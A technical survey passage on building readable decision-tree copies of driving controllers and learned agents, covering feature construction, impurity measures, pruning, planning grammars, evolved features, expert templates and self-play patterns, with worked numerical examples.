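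$$\text{sep}(\text{pos}(i),\ \text{pos}(\text{fj}(i)))$$

A driver who approaches a junction also wants to know whether someone else will get there first. Each junction joins two points on the track, and twin switches from one to the other. Starting from vehicle $i$, the construction goes as follows:

1. fj finds the next junction.
2. twin moves to the junction's other position.
3. ba finds the next vehicle behind that position, which is the one approaching the junction from the other side.
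4. pos reads that vehicle's position.
5. sep gives its distance to the junction.
6. sub subtracts this from vehicle $i$'s own distance to the junction.

The result has a depth of six. If vehicle $i$ is 30 metres from the junction and the other vehicle is 22 metres from it, the feature equals 8, meaning the other vehicle is 8 metres closer. The formula is long, but drivers routinely make this comparison.

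With $r = 6$, the operators generate 308 features. Bewley and colleagues say the vast majority are irrelevant to the controllers they copied. The list is this short partly because the types rule out most combinations and partly because every feature starts from a single vehicle.

### Charging more for larger errors

Vehicles in the simulator choose among five levels of acceleration. Gini impurity treats every disagreement between actions alike, so it counts confusing hard braking with slightly gentler braking as no better than confusing it with full acceleration. Bewley and colleagues replace it with an impurity that uses the penalty $\ell$:

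$$I(n) = \sum_{a} \sum_{a'} P_n(a)\, P_n(a')\, \ell(a, a')$$

$P_n(a)$ is the share of examples at node $n$ that have action $a$. In the experiment, the penalty is the distance between levels, $\ell(a, a') = |a - a'|$, so $I(n)$ is the average difference between the actions of two examples drawn at random from the node.

Suppose half of a node's examples carry level 1, 30% carry level 2 and 20% carry level 5. Each pair of different levels appears twice in the sum, so

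$$I(n) = 2\,(0.5 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 4 + 0.3 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 3) = 1.46,$$

while the Gini impurity is 1 − 0.25 − 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.62. If the last group carried level 3 instead of level 5, the Gini impurity would still be 0.62, but $I(n)$ would fall to 0.82.

The change can alter which test CART picks. Take two candidate splits of the same node, one that separates the level 1 examples from the rest and one that separates the level 5 examples from the rest:

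| Split | Drop in Gini impurity | Drop in $I(n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| level 1 against levels 2 and 5 | 0.380 | 0.740 |
| level 5 against levels 1 and 2 | 0.245 | 1.085 |

CART splits off the largest group with Gini impurity, but with the new impurity it first splits off the group whose actions differ most from the others and leaves the small difference between levels 1 and 2 for later. If pruning prevents the later split, the remaining errors are mostly small. Fidelity does not measure this benefit because it counts only exact agreement.

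### Pruning the tree

A tree that grows until every leaf is pure fits the recorded actions perfectly, including any accidents of the sample. Cost-complexity pruning, which Breiman and colleagues published with CART in 1984, puts a price on each leaf. The cost of a tree $T$ is

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the share of training examples that the tree gets wrong, $|T|$ is its number of leaves and $\alpha$ is the price per leaf. When $\alpha$ is zero, the full tree costs least. As the price rises, it becomes worthwhile to replace some branches with a single leaf. For the branch $T_t$ that starts at node $t$, this happens when $\alpha$ reaches

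$$g(t) = \frac{R(t) - R(T_t)}{|T_t| - 1}.$$

$R(T_t)$ is the error the branch contributes, and $R(t)$ is the error the node would contribute if it were a leaf. The algorithm removes the branch with the lowest $g$, recalculates $g$ and repeats until only the root remains.

For example, suppose a tree is trained on 1,000 examples. One branch has five leaves and makes 10 errors, but would make 30 if replaced by a single leaf, so its $g$ is (0.030 − 0.010) ÷ 4 = 0.005. Another has two leaves and makes 4 errors, but would make 6 as a single leaf, so its $g$ is 0.002. Pruning removes the two-leaf branch first because its extra leaf prevents only two errors, compared with an average of five for each extra leaf in the larger branch.

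The formula penalizes the number of leaves, not the complexity of the tests, so a test on the vehicle's own speed adds the same penalty as a test on the six-operator junction feature. Pruning therefore makes the tree smaller without favouring simpler features, and it eliminates a complicated feature only if it happens to remove every branch that tests it.

Training error never falls as the tree shrinks, so it can't be used to choose the best tree in the sequence. Bewley and colleagues instead measured accuracy on separate validation data and compared it with the numbers of leaves and features used. They chose the full tree and five pruned ones for testing.

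*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* compares three strategies other than cost-complexity pruning. It has the advantage of using agents that learned by reinforcement learning. It starts from surrogate trees of up to 1,024 leaves for ten agents, on tasks ranging from balancing a pole to controlling simulated robots.

| Strategy | What it removes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
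| maximum depth | everything below a chosen level | the shape of the tree |
| maximum impurity | splits in nodes that are already nearly pure | the training examples at each node |
| adaptive constrained pruning (DACP) | the nodes that the tree visits least when it acts | visit counts and measured reward |

After each cut, a clean-up step merges neighbouring leaves that carry the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

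DACP has to check the reward because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, such as one that prevents a crash. It removes a batch of nodes, runs the pruned tree and accepts the cut only if the reward stays high enough. Otherwise, it halves the batch and tries each part, until it has isolated the crucial nodes. Suppose the original tree earns a reward of 200, the user allows a loss of 5% of that per step, and the floor is 80% of the original reward. The first cut must leave a reward of at least 190. If it leaves 192, the next must leave at least 182, and no cut may take the reward below 160.

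DACP did best in most environments, though all three strategies followed similar curves. Reward usually fell slowly as the tree shrank, then dropped sharply below some size. On one lunar landing task, DACP's rewards did not fall steadily. The 1,024-leaf tree earned 89.8% of the network's reward, a tree with 116 leaves earned 52.4%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78.4%. Rewards varied so much between episodes that chance may explain part of this recovery. Even so, the 32-leaf tree earned only about an eighth less than the 1,024-leaf tree, which suggests that much of the original tree was unnecessary.

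DACP is less suitable for explanation than these results suggest because it checks reward but not fidelity. A pruned tree may therefore score well but copy its network poorly, as the RoadRunner surrogate did. A version for surrogate trees could run the same search with a limit on lost fidelity. Pruning also cannot make up for missing features. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the trees earned only 56% and 46% of their networks' rewards before pruning.

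### What happened in the traffic simulator

Bewley and colleagues ran 11 vehicles at a time on five tracks. All the vehicles followed the same controller, so each one supplied training examples. After balancing the data across the five acceleration levels, they had 125,000 examples with 308 features each.

They copied two controllers that they had written by hand. The first is itself a decision tree, with 39 leaves and six features, so a perfect copy is possible in principle. The features include the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next junction, and the separations and speeds of other vehicles approaching that junction. The second controller keeps some of this logic but considers more vehicles and adjusts its acceleration in proportion to an error signal, which no finite tree can reproduce exactly. Neither controller was a learned policy, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about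 reinforcement learning agents.

On average, the smallest of the chosen trees agreed with its controller on more than 90% of test examples, and the second smallest on more than 95%. Accuracy for the second controller levelled off at about 97.5%. Bewley and colleagues also trained a tree with only the six features that the first controller uses. This tree was somewhat more accurate, but it beat the full tree and the two least pruned ones by less than 0.25% for both controllers. The roughly 300 irrelevant columns therefore reduced accuracy very little, though similar accuracy doesn't prove that the trees found the same six features.

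The trees then controlled the vehicles for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Collisions and traffic standstills counted as failures. Trees averaged one or two failures for the first controller and three or four for the second, and these figures stayed about the same down to the second-smallest tree. The six true features gave no significant advantage in this test. Medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest ones, perhaps because a tree with fewer leaves changes its acceleration less often and so drives more smoothly.

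A third comparison used a "naive" feature set, meant to represent what someone might choose without knowing the domain. It described nearby vehicles by their distance, angle, velocity and heading relative to the agent. Trees with these features were less accurate and could not drive acceptably. Bewley and colleagues rightly conclude that choosing the right representation is essential, but the comparison is rather lopsided because the naive set contained no information about junctions, which both controllers depended on. A tree with the raw positions and speeds of the same vehicles and junctions would have been a better comparison, because it would have lacked only the constructed features.

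The main result is thus about selection. If the list contains the right features, as this one did by design for the first controller, CART can pick out enough of them to copy a controller well, even when they are only about one column in fifty. (Bewley and colleagues also trained some trees on a single track to see whether these would work on the others.)

Bewley and colleagues wrote that they were already applying the method to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Later in 2020, Bewley and Lawry fitted trees to a learned agent that lands a spacecraft, but they used the eight variables supplied by the environment and said that this bypassed the challenging step of finding a representation. The tree they chose had 450 leaves, though some of these served to predict future reward and movement rather than to copy actions. In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*,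 Bewley used trees to show how agents change during training and to learn reward functions from human feedback. The thesis abstract mentions no study of constructed features for a learned policy, and none has turned up elsewhere, though one may exist.

### Why the list soon becomes too long

A list of 308 features is short enough for any computer, but few sets of operators are so economical. Suppose there are eight base features and four operators that each take two inputs, such as addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with no types to restrict them. If $N_d$ is the number of expressions with a depth of at most $d$, every expression in the next round is either a base feature or an operator applied to an ordered pair from the current list:

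$$N_{d+1} = 8 + 4N_d^2, \qquad N_0 = 8.$$

Each round roughly squares the size of the list. The last column shows the memory needed for 125,000 examples at eight bytes per value.

| Maximum depth | Expressions | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 megabytes |
| 1 | 264 | 264 megabytes |
| 2 | 278,792 | 279 gigabytes |
| 3 | about 311 billion | 311 million gigabytes |

At this rate, a feature such as the depth-six junction comparison is far too deep to generate. Even a thousand times more memory would not be enough for one more round.

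A long list also makes selection less reliable. Consider a node deep in the tree with ten examples, five of them labelled "brake" and five "keep speed". A feature that has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour might put these examples in any order. The probability that it happens to put all five braking examples at one end is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{2}{252} \approx 0.8\%.$$

Among 308 such features, two or three would split the node perfectly by luck. Among 278,792, about 2,200 would, and CART could not distinguish a feature the agent uses from the lucky ones. Real features are correlated, so the exact figures would differ. But tests low in the tree deserve less trust as the list grows, which is another reason to prune.

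Many of the expressions are duplicates, however. Addition and multiplication give the same result in either order, and subtracting any feature from itself gives zero. Only 194 of the 264 expressions up to depth one are distinct. Removing the other 70 before the next round nearly halves the number of expressions that round produces, from 278,792 to 150,552, even before the program checks the new ones for duplicates.

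Types do not prevent duplicate features. On a simple loop of track, the vehicle in front of the vehicle behind $i$ is $i$ itself, so speed(fa(ba($i$))) duplicates speed($i$) at depth three. Bewley and colleagues do not describe any check for such duplicates.

### Removing duplicates with a grammar and a price

Researchers in generalized planning have developed a systematic way to find duplicate features. They look for a single policy that solves every problem of a given kind, however many objects it involves. Their policies are sets of rules rather than trees, and the studies described here use planners and logical solvers rather than reinforcement learning. But they also have to choose a few readable features from a large number of combinations.

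Bonet, Francès and Geffner (2019), in *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans*, built their features with description logic, a formal language for defining sets of objects. It has two kinds of expression. A concept is a set of objects with some property, such as the clear blocks, and a role is a relation between pairs of objects, such as one block resting on another. A grammar specifies how to combine simple concepts and roles into more complex ones. Their standard test is Blocksworld, in which a gripper moves one block at a time between towers and the table. If the goal is to clear a block called A, the grammar produces expressions like these:

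| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| clear | the blocks that are clear |
| {A} | block A alone |
| clear ⊓ {A} | block A if it is clear, and otherwise nothing |
| ∃on.{A} | the block directly on top of A |
| ∃on⁺.{A} | every block above A |

The plus sign means that the relation may apply several times in a row. The program turns each concept into a feature by counting the objects in it. A concept that never contains more than one object gives a yes-or-no feature.

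The grammar also includes distance features, which count steps along a relation. In a task where an agent collects rewards on a grid with blocked cells, Bonet and colleagues obtained the feature "steps to the nearest reward through unblocked cells". In a maze game such as MsPacman, a similar operator could provide route lengths, which straight-line distances don't capture.

Bonet and colleagues measure a feature's size by the number of grammar rules needed to produce it. Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, count the symbols in its expression. By this count, "holding" has size one, "clear ⊓ {A}" has size three and "∃on⁺.{A}" has size four, since the plus sign counts as a symbol. They generated all features up to size eight, or nine in one domain. To limit the number of combinations, they also left out some constructions,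 including unions of concepts and chains of two different roles.

The program then removes duplicates by comparing values on sampled states. In the version by Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, a feature $f$ is redundant if there is a cheaper feature $g$ with

$$f(s) = g(s) \quad \text{for every sampled state } s.$$

If the two are equally complex, the program keeps the one that comes first in a fixed order. This requires no proof that two formulas are equivalent, because the program only compares columns of numbers. The earlier systems by Bonet and colleagues and by Francès and colleagues apply a similar test to concepts during generation, so a discarded concept never becomes part of a larger one.

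### A Blocksworld example

Suppose C is on B, B is on A, and D stands alone on the table. To clear A, the gripper picks up C, puts it on the table and then picks up B. The concept "clear" has size one, while "has nothing on top", which the grammar expresses as ¬∃on⁻¹.⊤, has size five (on⁻¹ reverses the relation, and ⊤ stands for any object).

| Situation | Holding a block? | Number of blocks above A | Clear | Nothing on top |
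|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | no | 2 | C, D | C, D |
| gripper holds C | yes | 1 | B, D | B, C, D |
| C is on the table | no | 1 | B, C, D | B, C, D |
| gripper holds B | yes | 0 | A, C, D | A, B, C, D |

The last two columns match whenever the gripper is empty. They differ in the second and fourth rows because, in this version of Blocksworld, a held block does not count as clear. If the sample contained only states with an empty gripper, the program would discard "nothing on top" and keep the simpler "clear". If the sample includes the state in the second or fourth row, the program keeps both concepts. The rule can therefore discard a feature that would matter in states missing from the sample, and sampling widely is the remedy.

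After removing duplicates, Francès and colleagues had 532 features for clearing a block, generated from one training problem with five blocks. A solver then looked for the cheapest set of features that could support a correct policy on the training problem. It chose three, with a total cost of eight: whether the target block is clear, whether the gripper holds a block, and how many blocks are above the target. The policy amounts to the following rules:

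- If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above the target, pick one of them up.
- If the gripper holds one block and there are still others above the target, put the held block down anywhere except above the target.
- If the gripper holds the target itself, put it on the table.

Francès and colleagues proved that this policy works for any number of blocks. The last rule explains why the solver needed the feature "the target is clear". When the gripper holds the target, no blocks are above it, but it does not count as clear, so the number of blocks above it can't show whether the goal has been reached.

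### What a tree learner can borrow

These planning methods use a feature's complexity both to limit the list of candidates and to choose among them. The solver minimises the total complexity of the features it selects, so it uses a complicated one only when simpler ones won't do. Interpretable imitation learning does not penalise complexity, because CART picks whichever feature reduces impurity most, even if the advantage is tiny and the feature is six operators deep. Subtracting a small penalty for feature depth from each split's score might help.

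Removing features with identical values also transfers easily to trees, and trees let a program remove more than exact duplicates. An axis-aligned split depends only on how a feature orders the states, so doubling a feature or reversing its sign leaves the available splits unchanged. For example, "my speed minus the speed of the car ahead" offers the same splits as "the speed of the car ahead minus my speed". A program can therefore drop any column that puts the sampled states in the same order as a simpler column, or in exactly the reverse order. It should do so only after generating the whole list, because two features that offer the same splits can offer different ones when combined with a third. For instance, $2x$ and $x$ give the same splits, but $2x + y$ and $x + y$ do not.

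Bonet and Geffner use a looser test, which would be risky for trees. It treats two features as equivalent if, in every sampled transition, they are zero at the same moments and rise or fall together. This suits their rules, which depend only on whether a number is zero and whether it goes up or down. But a tree may need to test whether the gap to the next car is under 20 metres, and two features that rise and fall together can still drop below that threshold in different states.

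In the planning studies, the grammar, the complexity limit and the removal of duplicates kept the feature lists short. Bonet and colleagues had 130 to 657 features per domain, and Francès and colleagues had 188 to 1,896. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (Hofmann and Geffner, 2024) extended the method to actions with uncertain outcomes and allowed features with a complexity of up to 15. No policy used a feature with a complexity above 10, which suggests that the useful features in these domains are fairly simple. The first version of the method solved every test problem in seven of 12 domains. In four of the others, the solver ran out of memory or exceeded its size limits, and in the fifth, it found no policy within the complexity limit. A second version, which specified forbidden moves instead of forbidden states, succeeded in two more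 domains.

The solver in these methods must process the features together with every state and transition in the training problems, so it reaches its limits sooner than CART would. Bonet and Geffner replaced it with a faster, approximate selection method that they say can handle hundreds of thousands of features, but that is not guaranteed to find a policy whenever the features allow one. That would be enough for the 278,792 expressions up to depth two in the arithmetic example, but not for the 311 billion up to depth three. Removing duplicates also eliminates more candidates in planning than in driving, because planning features are mostly small whole numbers and different formulas often give identical values. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so two formulas for them will rarely agree on every sampled state unless they are equivalent by definition.

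## Searching for features when there are too many to list

When there are billions of possible features, a program can look at only a small part of the list. It can build a few features at random and improve them over many rounds, or start from formulas an expert considers likely to matter. It can also skip the list and combine variables while it chooses each split. All three methods are practical on an ordinary computer, but the features they find are often harder to name than those in a typed list.

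### Evolving a small population of features

Evolutionary feature synthesis keeps a limited number of features at a time, called the population, and keeps replacing the weakest. A version from 2020 copies the policies of trained networks. It works as follows:

1. Put every base feature into the population, where it stays for the whole search.
2. Draw an operator at random and apply it to one or two random features from the population. Repeat this to get a batch of new features.
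3. Score each feature by how closely it tracks the quantity to predict.
4. Keep the features with the best scores, discard the others and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, combine the survivors into a weighted sum, with weights that minimise the squared error.

The program does this once for each action, with a target of 1 in states where the network took that action and 0 in all others. To control the agent, the program computes each action's weighted sum and takes the action with the largest sum.

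The usual score depends on the correlation between the feature's values $x_i$ and the targets $y_i$ over $n$ recorded states:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{n\,\sigma_x \sigma_y}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations. Only the strength of the correlation matters, so a feature and its negative score the same. In the earlier two-speed example, where the agent brakes if its own speed, $x_1$, exceeds the speed of the car ahead, $x_2$, the correlations are:

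| Feature | Correlation with braking |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.58 |
| $x_2$ | −0.58 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.82 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 |
| $x_1 \times x_2$ | 0 |

The search keeps the difference and drops the sum and the product. In the next round, it can build new features from the difference. If it divides the gap by the difference, it gets the time the agent needs to catch up, without listing the other expressions of that depth. A search that builds ten features a round for 50 rounds examines only 500 candidates.

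The drawback is that the search can discard a feature that is weak on its own but needed to build a stronger one. For example, if the agent's behaviour depended on a complicated function of $x_1 + x_2$, the search might discard the sum before building that function. Enumeration avoids this problem because it keeps weak features along with strong ones.

### Searching over the operators as well

The choice of operators matters as much as the choice of features, and the 2020 version searches for both. It starts with 19 operators, including arithmetic, roots, powers, sines and logarithms. Each candidate set is represented by a string of 19 ones and zeros marking which operators are in use, so there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible sets. A genetic algorithm mixes pairs of good strings and occasionally flips digits. It scores each set by running a shortened feature search with those operators and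 measuring the reward of the resulting policy.

An optional last step simplifies the policy. The program ranks the finished features by how strongly they are statistically related to the action, then adds them to the model one at a time, refitting the weights after each addition. This produces a series of policies, and the user can pick the smallest one that still performs well.

Tests of the method, with 30 runs per task, covered a simulated industrial plant and three standard control tasks: cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart), mountain car (rocking an underpowered car out of a valley) and acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm). On all four tasks, the evolved policies earned more reward than the networks they copied. They also beat policies from tree-based genetic programming, which evolves whole formulas, but they took 2.7 to 15.9 times as long to train.

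The simplification step gave the most useful result. On mountain car, a policy that used only the base features took 195 steps on average to reach the goal, and adding one constructed feature cut this to 119. On acrobot, policies needed at least four constructed features to perform reasonably well. On cart-pole and the industrial plant, small models did better than medium-sized ones, so constructing features beyond the first few helped little.

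The copy beat the original on every task, which is a bit suspicious. This is probably because the genetic algorithm chose operators by reward, so the search improved the policy as well as copying it. In the experiments, choosing operators this way raised the reward but made the fit to the network's actions worse, especially on cart-pole. That is fine for someone who wants a good controller, but fidelity is the better criterion for someone who wants to know what the network does.

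None of these scores are evidence about trees, because the method outputs one weighted sum per action and contains no tests or branches. Its search loop could supply features to a tree learner, but it would need a different score. Suppose an agent fires its engine only when a quantity that varies evenly between −1 and 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between that quantity and firing is zero, yet a tree can reproduce the rule exactly with two splits. Scoring each feature by the drop in impurity from its best split would suit a tree better, though it can still miss features that only become useful further down the tree. The loop would also need a check for near-duplicates, or several versions of one good feature could fill the population.

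### Three logarithms for one pole

For cart-pole, the genetic algorithm chose ten operators: the four arithmetic ones, the remainder after division, the logistic function, squaring and three logarithms, to base 2, base 10 and base $e$. These logarithms differ only by a constant factor:

$$\log_2 x \approx 1.44 \ln x, \qquad \log_{10} x \approx 0.43 \ln x$$

A weighted sum can absorb the factor into its weight, and an axis-aligned split can absorb it into its threshold, so the three logarithm operators differ in effect only inside larger formulas. Their presence may be an accident, since nothing in the search favored removing a redundant operator. It may also have helped by making logarithms more common, because they were three of the ten operators that step 2 could draw.

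A reader learns little from the logarithm of a pole's angle. It is even less intuitive than Zytek and colleagues' example of log(humidity), because an angle can be zero or negative, where the logarithm is undefined. The program handles these values by wrapping each logarithm in a protective function, so the reader has to learn a rule that has nothing to do with poles. The result also depends on the unit, since the natural logarithm of a 10-degree angle is 2.30 when the angle is measured in degrees and −1.75 when it is measured in radians. Typed operators would have ruled out this use of logarithms before the search began. Without types, the designer should at least remove duplicate operators and any function that domain experts never apply to such quantities.

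### Asking an expert for the formula

An expert may know the right formula, or most of it, before any search starts. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, present a program that lets the user supply algebraic expressions for the tests in a tree. The user may leave some of the numbers open. For two cars, with $d$ as the distance between them, $v_o$ as our own speed and $v_f$ as the speed of the car in front, a template might be

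$$d + (v_o - v_f) \cdot c_0 > c_1, \qquad c_1 \in \{0, 5, 10\}.$$

At each node, the program tries all three values of $c_1$ and finds a good $c_0$ by curve fitting. It then compares the result with the other tests and picks the one that leaves the lowest impurity. The same template can therefore appear in several nodes with different constants.

Users can also give each kind of test a priority between 0 and 1, and the program divides a test's impurity by its priority. Suppose an axis-aligned split has priority 1 and leaves an impurity of 0.30, while an oblique split has priority 0.5 and leaves 0.20. The adjusted impurities are 0.30 and 0.40, so the program picks the axis-aligned split. It would pick the oblique split only if that split's impurity were below 0.15. CART has no penalty for feature depth, and a similar rule could add one. The program uses tests with a priority of 0 only as a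 last resort, so an expert can supply a few good formulas without covering every case.

The main example is a cruise controller that must never hit the car in front but should stay close to it. Ashok and colleagues compare several ways to write it down:

| Form | Size |
|---|---|
| lookup table | about 300,000 lines |
| binary decision diagram (a graph of tests on single bits) | 1,448 nodes |
| tree with standard tests | 987 nodes |
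| tree with the expert's formulas | 11 nodes |
| tree that may discard permitted actions | 3 nodes |

The 11-node tree gets its tests from the equations of motion. Each car can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, or hold its speed. The worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. To decide whether accelerating is safe, the tree calculates the distance between the cars if ours accelerates for one time step and then brakes until both reach their minimum speed, which is −6 in this model. For a step of one second, this works out as

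$$d + \frac{(v_f + 6)^2}{4} - (v_o + 7) - \frac{(v_o + 8)^2}{4}.$$

With both cars at 10 metres per second and a distance of 30 metres, the result is 30 + 64 − 17 − 81 = −4 metres, so accelerating could cause a crash. The same calculation for holding the current speed gives 14 metres, which is safe if the required distance is smaller. An oblique split can't make this comparison because the speeds are squared. The formula looks complicated but is easy to interpret as the distance that would remain if the driver in front did the worst possible thing.

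The three-node tree is less useful than its size suggests because it keeps only some of the safe actions, whereas the original controller lists all of them in each state. The tree brakes until the car reaches minimum speed, which is safe but does nothing to keep it near the car in front.

Discarding actions can still reveal useful facts about a controller or its model. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) used the first version of *dtControl* to shrink a tree for heating ten rooms from 8,648 tests to three. The smaller tree showed that the controller needed temperature sensors in only two rooms. A small tree for the cruise-control model showed the car slowing down when the one in front was far away, which exposed a bug in the model. But these reductions came from choosing among permitted actions. A surrogate tree can't do this if it must faithfully match a trained network that always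 picks a single action.

The controllers also differ from learned agents. They come from tools that construct controllers with a proof of correctness, or from model checkers, which calculate strategies for a mathematical model of the system. The program reproduces these controllers exactly, or picks a subset of their permitted actions, and doesn't need to generalise to new states. In the cruise-control example, the expert's equations also govern the model from which the controller was built, so they fit well, as expected. A network that learned to drive by trial and error would only approximate those equations, and a tree would need extra branches wherever the network deviated from them. The evidence that the expert's formulas shrink trees is also limited, since the drop from 987 nodes to 11 is a single case and the larger benchmarks in *dtControl 2.0* test other improvements.

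A language model could perhaps write the templates when no expert is available. In iTRACE, the nearest tested method, the features GPT-4o listed were mostly direct measurements, so the results don't show whether a language model can propose good formulas that combine measurements.

### Evolving a formula at each node

Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, search for formulas without an expert. Each node of their tree tests a weighted sum of terms, and each term is a product of powers of the state variables:

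$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i \prod_{j=1}^{d} x_j^{\,b_{ij}} + \theta_1$$

The exponents $b_{ij}$ are whole numbers from −3 to 3, and an exponent of zero removes the variable from the term. A node can test whether $f(x)$ is at most zero, or whether its absolute value is below some limit.

The search has two levels. An outer search proposes the exponents, which fix the shape of the formula, and an inner search finds the weights and thresholds that give the purest split for that shape. Among the shapes that reach a required purity, the outer search ranks those with fewer non-zero exponents higher. This favours simplicity more directly than pruning, which only removes nodes. With three terms, two variables allow 7⁶ = 117,649 choices of exponents and eight variables allow about 2 × 10²⁰, so an evolutionary algorithm samples the choices instead of trying them all.

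On mountain car, the method copied a trained agent from 10,000 recorded steps. The resulting tree has only two tests, in which $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the car's position and velocity after rescaling:

$$\left|\,0.96 - \frac{0.63}{\hat{x}^2} + \frac{0.28}{\hat{v}} - 0.22\,\hat{x}\hat{v}\,\right| \le 0.36$$

$$\left|\,1.39 - 0.28\,\hat{x}^2 - 0.30\,\hat{v}^2\,\right| \le 0.53$$

If the state fails the top test, the car accelerates left. If it passes only the top test, the car does nothing, and if it passes both, the car accelerates right. The tree disagreed with the agent in about 8.1% of states (a fidelity of about 92%) and reached the goal in 99.8% of episodes.

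Two tests are few enough to remember, but it's hard to say what they mean. The bottom one is equivalent to

$$0.86 \le 0.28\,\hat{x}^2 + 0.30\,\hat{v}^2 \le 1.92,$$

which is a band between two ellipses on a graph of position against velocity. A reader can at least picture that. The top test adds the inverse square of the position to the inverse of the velocity and the product of the two, and no driver or physicist has a word for the result. Dhebar and colleagues describe their rules as relatively interpretable, by which they mean compared with a neural network. That is a fair claim but a modest one. Their measure of complexity also charges the same for $\hat{x}$ as for $1/\hat{x}^3$, so it can't steer the search towards the formula that a person would find easier.

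They then keep only the top of the tree and adjust its weights to increase reward. As with the evolved operators, this may produce a better controller, but the tree is no longer trained to copy the agent. Anyone who uses it as an explanation should measure its fidelity again.

### Defining a feature once and using it in many nodes

When every node in a tree has its own formula, the reader has to work out each one separately. The tree would be easier to read if it defined a few features once and reused them throughout. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in a hand-written controller for LunarLander. The controller first turns the eight state variables into two quantities, "angle-to-do" and "hover-to-do", which describe how much the craft still has to correct its tilt and its height. It then tests these quantities to choose an engine. When Ding and colleagues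 drew the controller as an ordinary tree, the same group of tests appeared on several branches.

The cascading decision tree has two parts that imitate this design. A feature tree tests the raw variables, and each of its leaves defines a few weighted sums of them. A decision tree then tests those sums and picks the action. During training, each test gives a probability of going left or right instead of a firm answer, so all the weights can be adjusted together by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Once trained, the tree takes the most likely leaf.

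The sharing saves weights. Suppose the decision part has $M$ tests and the state has $R$ variables. With a separate weighted sum in each test, the tree needs $M \times R$ weights. If all the tests use the same $K$ constructed features, it needs $K \times R$ weights to define them and $M \times K$ to test them, which is a saving whenever

$$K < \frac{M \times R}{M + R}.$$

For 15 tests, eight variables and two features, the number falls from 15 × 8 = 120 to (2 × 8) + (15 × 2) = 46. This count leaves out the tests in the feature tree and assumes a single set of feature definitions, but each leaf of the feature tree has its own set. A larger feature tree therefore saves less. It is also harder to read, because the same symbol stands for different sums in different states.

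Ding and colleagues report that cascading trees performed better than ordinary soft trees on cart-pole, mountain car and LunarLander, with smaller models. But a learned sum has no label like the LunarLander controller's "angle-to-do", so the reader has to guess what it means from its eight weights. Ding and colleagues also found that trees trained to copy an agent differed markedly from one run to the next, in structure and in which variables appeared to matter. A name that fits a learned feature in one run might therefore not fit any feature in the next.

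### Growing features in self-play and thinning them with a tree

In board games, the useful features are patterns of pieces. A Go program can list every pattern in a 3 × 3 area. The eight points around a move can each be empty, black or white, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 patterns if we ignore the edge of the board. In chess, each square can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, counting both colours, so the same area has 13⁸ patterns, or about 816 million.

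*Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from simple patterns and builds larger ones while the agent plays against itself. Each feature describes a possible move and its surroundings, and equals 1 if the pattern matches and 0 if not. A starting feature tests one condition on the board, such as "there is a white stone next to this point". The program then combines pairs of features, which it may rotate or reflect. Two starting features can form "this move goes between two white stones", and another step can produce "this move completes or breaks a line of four".

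The agent gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that match a move, and prefers moves with a high total. It learns the weights by imitating Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out many possible continuations of the game. A new feature starts with a weight of zero, so it has no effect until training changes that weight. The agent starts with 72 to 452 features, depending on the game, and adds as many as 400 more.

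Many of these features overlap. Whenever a compound pattern matches, the simpler patterns inside it match too. The rules of a game can also make two features equivalent. In chess, pawns move diagonally only to capture, so "a pawn moves diagonally" and "a pawn moves diagonally onto an enemy piece" pick out the same moves. The players' habits also create overlap. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the search almost always opens in the centre, so some patterns nearly always occur on the second player's first turn and others almost never do. This overlap makes individual weights hard to interpret, because the credit for one idea can be spread over several features.

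A decision tree narrows the list of features as it grows. Once it has split on a feature, a near-duplicate adds almost no information, so the tree splits on other features instead. A tree with up to $d$ levels of tests can use at most $2^d - 1$ features, which is seven for three levels and 31 for five. Soemers and colleagues use trees that take a state and one possible move as input and rate that move. A tree that picked a move directly would need a separate label for each of the hundreds or thousands of moves in a large game.

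To see whether the selected features were useful, they let the trees guide a tree search with one second per move and played it against the same kind of search without guidance. The results below cover 30 games, from chess and Go to less familiar ones, for trees that predict the agent's total score for a move:

| Guide | Most features it can use | Median win rate | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
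| tree with 1 level | 1 | 61% | 64% |
| tree with 3 levels | 7 | 69% | 70% |
| tree with 5 levels | 31 | 63% | 66% |
| tree with 10 levels | all of them | 67% | 59% |
| full agent | 472 to 852 | 69% | 58% |

Seven features matched the full set's median result and clearly beat its mean. Soemers and colleagues think this is because checking hundreds of patterns takes time that the search could spend looking ahead. The result shows that a short list can keep much of what is useful for play, but it doesn't measure how closely the trees copied the agent.

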